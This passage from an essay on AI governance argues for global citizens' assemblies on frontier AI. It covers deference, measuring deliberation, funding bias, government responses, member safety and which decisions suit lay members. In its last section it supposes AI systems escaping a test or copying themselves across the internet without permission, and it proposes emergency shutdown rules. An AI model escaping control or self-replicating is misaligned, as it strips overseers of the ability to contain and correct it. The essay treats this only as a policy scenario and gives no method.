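Step 2 is awkward for supporters of assemblies, because they value deliberation for changing people's minds. In 2007 a citizens' assembly in Ontario, Canada, voted 94 to 8 for a new electoral system, but only 37% of voters supported it in the referendum that followed. If the assembly's vote had been binding, Ontario would have adopted a system that most of its voters rejected. In a more encouraging case, 64% of the members of Ireland's assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and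 66% of voters later agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

Patients trust surgeons, and the public accepts the verdicts of juries it has never met, but these are limited precedents for letting a global assembly set the acceptable risk of human extinction. A patient can usually ask for another surgeon. A jury applies a law that an elected parliament can change, whereas the assembly's members would be writing the rule themselves.

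Another reply is that people outside the assembly can have reasons to trust it. A Peruvian farmer can't study frontier AI for two weeks, but she can find out that the members were people like her, that none of them worked for a developer, and that they heard experts on both sides. This gives her some reason to think she might have reached a similar view, though less if she already disagrees strongly with the result, since the members may have started with different values from hers.

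Organisers could strengthen that reply by holding three assemblies, with separate members and separate experts. If the world would be evenly divided after deliberation, three independent random samples of 100 would all produce a majority for a pause only about 10% of the time. If 60% would support a pause, all three would do so about 92% of the time. Three matching results would therefore be good evidence that the outcome wasn't due to an unusual set of members or one persuasive witness. People outside the assemblies still wouldn't know the reasons for the result, so members should publish them in plain language, together with the best arguments of those who voted against.

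Lafont accepts mini-publics that start a wider debate instead of replacing it. They can challenge what a majority believes, alert the public when politicians ignore its considered opinion, or examine a problem before most people have thought about it. An advisory assembly on frontier AI could do all three without asking anyone to defer to its conclusions.

Her objection applies even more strongly to current practice. Billions of people already live with levels of risk chosen by company executives whom they didn't select and whose reasons they didn't hear. This doesn't entitle an assembly to make binding decisions, but anyone who rejects the assembly for demanding blind deference should first object to the present arrangement.

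### How to tell whether members reasoned well

People outside the assembly have more reason to listen to it if its members connected their conclusions to what they had learned. Simon Niemeyer of the University of Canberra and his colleagues have developed a way to measure this. They ask each member to rate a list of considerations, such as "a mistake could be irreversible", and to rank the policy options. Then they compare every pair of members. If the group has reasoned well, two members who agree about the considerations should mostly agree about the options too.

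Suppose two members' ratings of the considerations have a correlation of 0.8 and their rankings of the options have a correlation of 0.7, a gap of 0.1. If another pair agrees just as closely on the considerations but their rankings have a correlation of −0.3, the gap is 1.1. At least one member of the second pair may have missed how an option would work, or may be relying on a consideration that isn't on the list. Evaluators can compare the average gap before and after deliberation to see whether the group became more consistent.

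A low average gap doesn't show that the group was right. Members who heard only from AI company staff could reason consistently from a one-sided briefing. Evaluators should also test factual knowledge and ask witnesses on each side whether the members understood their case. Members also need enough time for their task. Four days may be enough to choose between three clear limits on risk, but is hardly enough to write a constitution.

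### Who pays and who writes the question

Companies that build AI have run several of the largest consultations on it so far, which is better than no consultation. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) cites reporting on Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that small groups usually write such rules in private. Meta's forums at least let outsiders discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

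A company that runs its own consultation can exclude topics from discussion. If it asks "How should our assistant handle political questions?", it has already assumed that there will be an assistant. Unless the organisers allow it, participants can't answer that the company should stop training larger models. The company also chooses who takes part, summarises what they say and decides how to respond. Even if each of these choices is reasonable, the result could still suit the company very well.

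Landemore's first tier would worsen this problem, since the developers' own products would conduct the interviews. A chatbot that asks about cures for cancer before it mentions catastrophe may get more hopeful answers, and hardly anyone would notice if a company changed the order. Landemore also worries about the summaries. A single model would produce one draft, with no independent record to check it against. Several models in dialogue might leave a record of the positions they considered and dropped, though a few labs would still control them all.

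Developers could supply the technology and the money without controlling the consultation. An independent committee would write the questions, including one about whether to build more capable systems at all. Auditors would read a random sample of conversations, and outside researchers would write their own competing summary of the same answers. The developers would pay in full before anyone saw the results, so they couldn't withdraw funding over opinions they disliked.

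Governments and foundations need similar limits. A foundation that has spent years warning about extinction could slant an assembly as easily as a company could. For instance, it could ask members how long a pause should last before asking whether there should be one.

### Whether anyone has to respond

Members of the 2021 climate assembly presented their declaration at the COP26 summit in Glasgow on 1 November 2021. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, praised the assembly. Among other things, the declaration called for enforcement of the Paris Agreement and for ecocide, the mass destruction of ecosystems, to become a crime. The Glasgow Climate Pact, which governments agreed at the end of the summit, included neither measure.

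The assembly got a hearing at COP26 but had no power over the outcome. It would be harsh to blame its members for this. Governments had spent years preparing their positions, and none of them had to respond to its declaration. The assembly met from October to December, so the summit also took place before its members had finished.

The 2026 assembly on food and climate ended with 22 calls to action, which no government is legally required to carry out. Its organisers have since joined the supporters of the campaign for a citizens' track on AI, which would give later assemblies a more definite audience. If all 193 UN member states replied to all 22 calls, there would be 4,246 answers to read. A government could also welcome every call and list programmes it had already planned. To show that the assembly made a difference, evaluators would need to find something a government would not have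 done without a call.

An assembly on frontier AI could make its recommendations easier to check by addressing each one to a particular body and setting a deadline. For example, it could recommend that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish, by 1 June, the highest chance of a catastrophic accident they will accept. Anyone could check whether each company had done so, whereas a recommendation that "governments should make AI safe" gives no one a specific task.

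Even a leader's promise to act on an assembly's proposals may not ensure that they are adopted. President Emmanuel Macron said that the French climate convention's proposals would go to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations "without filter". The convention produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three, and ministers and parliament weakened many of the others. The members met again in early 2021 and gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account.

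Companies can move faster than governments to accept a duty to respond. Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts and to answer its wider recommendations within 60 days. A frontier developer could make the same promise to a global assembly. The docking points in the Citizens' Track white paper would be more useful if governments also agreed to respond by a deadline and give reasons for each refusal.

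An assembly's members go home after the last session, so other people have to press for its conclusions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay less attention to mini-publics and more to enduring democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. Such publics, which include parties and unions, could keep up that pressure. AI companies' own staff could help too. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown.

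### Protecting members from authoritarian states

Members from the United Arab Emirates or Burkina Faso may have as much reason to fear being monitored as members from China. If they speak freely, they may be punished after the organisers have left. If fear leads them to say only what their governments would like, the assembly will misreport what people in those countries think.

Leaving these countries out would remove the danger but deny their people any say. Recruiting emigrants instead would be safer, but people who have left a country may think quite differently from those who stayed. Organisers should probably keep places for people living there and protect those members as well as they can.

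Reporting votes by country would reveal many members' individual votes. The 2021 assembly had 100 members from 49 countries, and China, India and the United States supplied 41 of them. The other 59 came from 46 countries, so at least 33 countries had only one member, whose vote a national result would have revealed. Larger groups can also be exposed if they vote unanimously. If each of five members independently has a 70% chance of supporting a proposal, all five will vote the same way about 17% of the time, and publishing the tally would reveal every vote. Organisers should report results only for large regions, and withhold even those when a region is unanimous.

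Members could also use a false first name, keep their cameras off in public sessions and leave at any time without losing their pay. Community hosts need the same protection, since police can find a local organisation more easily than a farmer. Anonymity makes it harder for the public to check that members are real and weren't planted, but an independent auditor could verify their identities and then destroy the records.

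None of this would stop a government that had put spyware on a member's phone. Recruiters should explain that risk before anyone enters the final draw, and organisers should drop a country if they can't find a host there who thinks taking part is reasonably safe. If the UN convened the assembly, members might get a little more protection, because the Secretary-General reports every year on reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN. Such a public report can embarrass a government, but it may come too late to protect the member.

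### Which decisions suit ordinary members

Randomly chosen people have no special ability to find out why an AI agent broke out of a test. Engineers have to read the logs, which may take weeks. An assembly can't handle an emergency either, because a system copying itself across the internet would spread faster than people working through interpreters could deliberate. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) suggests that assemblies do their work before and after such events, including setting bounds for officials in advance and later reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately.

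| Decision | Who should make it | What the assembly could do |
|---|---|---|
| How much catastrophic risk is acceptable for a given benefit | Legislators or regulators | Recommend a limit, with reasons |
| How likely a project is to cause a catastrophe | Independent experts | Say how to act when the experts disagree |
| Why an AI system escaped control | Technical investigators | Question them about gaps in their findings |
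| Whether to shut down a system tonight | Officials with legal authority | Set the bounds beforehand |
| Whether a company or regulator behaved acceptably | Courts, where someone may have broken a law | Judge the conduct against public norms |

Ordinary assembly members are well suited to judging how much risk is acceptable, because engineering can't settle how many lives a faster cure is worth. Polls aren't a good substitute. Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals. Assembly members, by contrast, can ask what a limit would prevent, who would lose from it and what would happen if another country ignored it.

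Assembly members can also decide what to do when experts disagree, which is partly a question of values. Suppose nine experts put a project's chance of killing everyone at one in 1,000 and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The median estimate is one in 1,000, but the average is about one in 92. If the assembly's limit is one in 500, the project passes if judged by the median but fails if judged by the average. Statisticians can explain why the two figures differ, but whether one alarming estimate should be enough to stop a project depends on how cautious people want to be. Members could settle that before they knew which company would benefit.

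Xiyue wants officials to know the limits on what they may do in an emergency, and citizens to know that officials will stay within them. An assembly might recommend, for example, that a regulator be allowed to shut down a data centre for up to 72 hours if two independent teams confirm that an AI system there is copying itself without permission. Keeping it shut for longer would require a court order, and the regulator would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. A nurse among the members might well be the first to point out that hospitals relying on the data centre would need a backup before any such rule took effect.

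A later assembly could then review what happened. Investigators would report the facts, and members would consider whether the company gave warning soon enough and whether officials stayed within the bounds and treated people abroad as carefully as people at home. Members would need documents that companies prefer to keep private, though a few details, such as an unfixed security flaw, would have to stay secret. A developer that wants the assembly's approval could agree, before it knows how members will judge its conduct, to release the rest.
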